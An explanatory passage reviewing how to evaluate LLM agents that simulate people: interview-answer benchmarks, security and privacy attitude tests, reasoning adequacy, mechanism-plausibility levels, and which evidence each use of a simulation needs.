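| The person's name | 7.1% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 85.9% |
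| The 100 most relevant past answers | 6.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 past answers in order of date | 5.7% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 89.3% |

All three judges found that past interviews reduced contradictions. But their counts for the same answers differed by a factor of almost three, so the table is more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how often an agent gets somebody wrong.

GPT-4.1 scored 85.9% on the multiple-choice questions when given only the person's name. It had presumably learned a good deal about these people from its training, which wouldn't be true for an ordinary participant. Public figures are also practised at being interviewed. The test measures how well an agent matches what they say in public and doesn't cover what they do.

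Li and colleagues also tested both whether an agent sounds like a person and whether it gets the facts about them right. They trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on each person's past answers. Compared with the same model given 100 past answers in its prompt, the trained copies came closer to the person's personality (77.8% against 74.8%) but contradicted the facts more often (16.6% against 13.8%). The researchers conclude that training captured how a person communicates but lost what the person knows. The multiple-choice results don't quite fit this conclusion, since the trained copies did better there too. Still, a rater who judged by manner could easily prefer the agent that made more false statements.

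### Sensible answers that people don't give

People often behave unwisely about security and privacy, so these are good areas in which to look for plausible mistakes. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 15 published studies of real people into 30 tests and scored twelve models from 0 to 100 on how well they reproduced the human findings. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64. Larger models often did worse, and GPT-4.1 came last, ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

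In one of the original studies, people revealed more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. One group of agents did the opposite. An agent explained its distrust of the quiz by saying, "I don't know who's asking these questions." This is sensible, and arguably shows better judgement than the human participants did. But the group scored 1 out of 100, which, by the scoring formula, means its members disclosed information on the quiz only about a fiftieth as often as on the survey.

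Interviewing a single agent would not reveal another failure. When 759 agents were asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 gave the highest possible answer. Any one of them would be believable as a careful person. With a different kind of persona, 461 of 759 gave that answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder.

A score of 50 on the benchmark's behaviour measure means that the change in circumstances, such as a more casual design, made no difference to the agents. When agents had only demographic facts, the median score was 51.5, so in a typical test the change made the expected behaviour only about 15% more common. The formula also gives more points for a larger effect, up to a hundredfold, without comparing it to the human effect, so agents that overreacted would outscore agents that reacted exactly as people do. This is a serious weakness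 because simulated effects were several times too large in Park and colleagues' experiments.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that a simulation that gets people's behaviour right could still mislead someone who wants to know why they behaved that way. For example, one teenager writes a post about a bad day but deletes the draft, worried that two friends will share screenshots. Another teenager never thinks of posting. Neither posts anything, so a simulation that gave both of them the second teenager's reasons would predict both outcomes correctly. But to help the first teenager, a platform would need to change who can see a post, which would do nothing for the second.

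They propose that evaluators also test for "representational adequacy", which means that an agent's reasoning matches what people in the simulated population would say in the same situation. Researchers would store each situation with the agent's reasoning and action, then ask people from that population whether the reasoning seems realistic. For example, the guests who missed Isabella's party could have stayed home because they forgot, were busy or disliked her. Attendance would be the same in each case, but only the last reason would matter to someone studying friendship.

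The proposal is untested, and Kim and Boggust describe the measurement as an open problem. Both sides of the comparison are unreliable, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation that had no influence on its choice, and people have only partial access to their own reasons and may report the more respectable ones. Asking teenagers whether an agent's reasoning is recognisable also brings back a kind of believability rating, though from judges who have been in the simulated situation.

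### From a pattern to an explanation

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) offers a scale for deciding what a simulation can explain. Its running example is a simulated platform whose users become polarised.

| Level | What the researchers have | On the simulated platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply, and the researchers watch |
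| 1 | A defined pattern that it reproduces | Posts split into two camps, and raters find the discussion believable |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a statement of which parts of the simulation stand for what | The feed amplifies posts that agents already agree with |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Starting opinions come from real surveys, and weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation, as in earlier research |

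A simulation supported only by believability ratings is at level 1. Its polarisation might come from the feed or from the wording of the agents' prompts, and the raters can't tell which. Anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a new feed is assuming that the feed caused the polarisation.

Level 3 is a wide category because any relevant evidence is enough to reach it. The scale also measures only explanation. A simulation can make useful predictions by the wrong means, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it, as long as somebody keeps checking the predictions against what happens. This is a problem for predicting the effects of a change nobody has tried, because there are no results to check against.

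Zhao and colleagues also warn against using evidence about individual agents to support claims about the society they form. For example, Smallville's ablations help explain what makes Klaus convincing, but not how friendships form in a town.

Realistic agents can even make an explanation harder to find. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, imagine rebuilding the Bass model, a classic account of how new products spread. In the original, a person has one probability of adopting the product because of advertising and another of adopting it because of neighbours who already have it. Anyone can change these two probabilities and see how the adoption curve changes.

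In the rebuilt version, 100 agents talk about the product. Each step of the model covers a year, so one chat of a few minutes between a gadget lover and a sceptic has to stand for twelve months of contact. If they chat naturally, they may discuss the weather instead of the product. If the designer tells them to discuss the product and decide, the designer writes much of the result into the prompt. The agents' added detail obscures any simple cause, while the designer's control keeps them from passing for real people. A good team might well find ways around some of the difficulties in this thought experiment, but it explains why more lifelike agents don't automatically make better science.

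### Where believability is the right target

Zeng and colleagues criticize language-model agents but still recommend them for situated role play and other work where wording matters, the conversation runs at its natural speed, and a stable role is more important than long-term change. A player questioning a suspect or a trainee facing an angry customer fits that description, and neither needs a character whose opinions correlate with political ideology as real people's do.

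A game needs little evidence beyond players' ratings, but an agent used for rehearsal needs more. Believability ratings measure whether a trainee takes the simulated angry customer seriously, which the exercise requires, but not whether the exercise teaches anything. A company could test this by having some trainees practise with the agent and others with an actor, then comparing how both groups handle real customers.

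Brainstorming may need the least accuracy of all. Zhao and colleagues describe a university emergency preparedness team that spent a year in 2024 and 2025 designing simulations with researchers. The team doubted the simulations' predictions even when the agents behaved believably. But when a simulated evacuation went wrong in an unrealistic way, team members noticed things they knew but had never written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps. They trusted the simulations more after the researchers tested one against a real graduation ceremony and it matched what the team had seen.

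| Use | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a game | Players accept the character and enjoy its company | Players' ratings |
| Rehearsal and training | The role is realistic, and practice carries over | Ratings by people who know the real situation, then trainees' results with real people |
| Brainstorming and early design | The simulation brings up problems worth checking | Experts' verdicts on the problems it suggested |
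| Predicting one person's answers | The agent knows that person, beyond their type | Answers the agent hasn't seen, compared with the person's own consistency |
| Estimating the opinions of a population | Averages, spread and correlations are right | A real survey of the same population |
| Predicting the effect of a change | The agents react by the right amount | Past experiments, compared in size as well as direction |
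| Explaining behaviour | The agents act for the right reasons | A stated cause, tests that remove it, and the judgement of the people concerned |

A simulation can move from one row to another when its use changes, even if its code stays the same. The emergency team could use merely believable agents to list hazards. But before using the same simulation to decide how many exits a stadium needs, the team would have to compare the simulated evacuation times with times from real drills.
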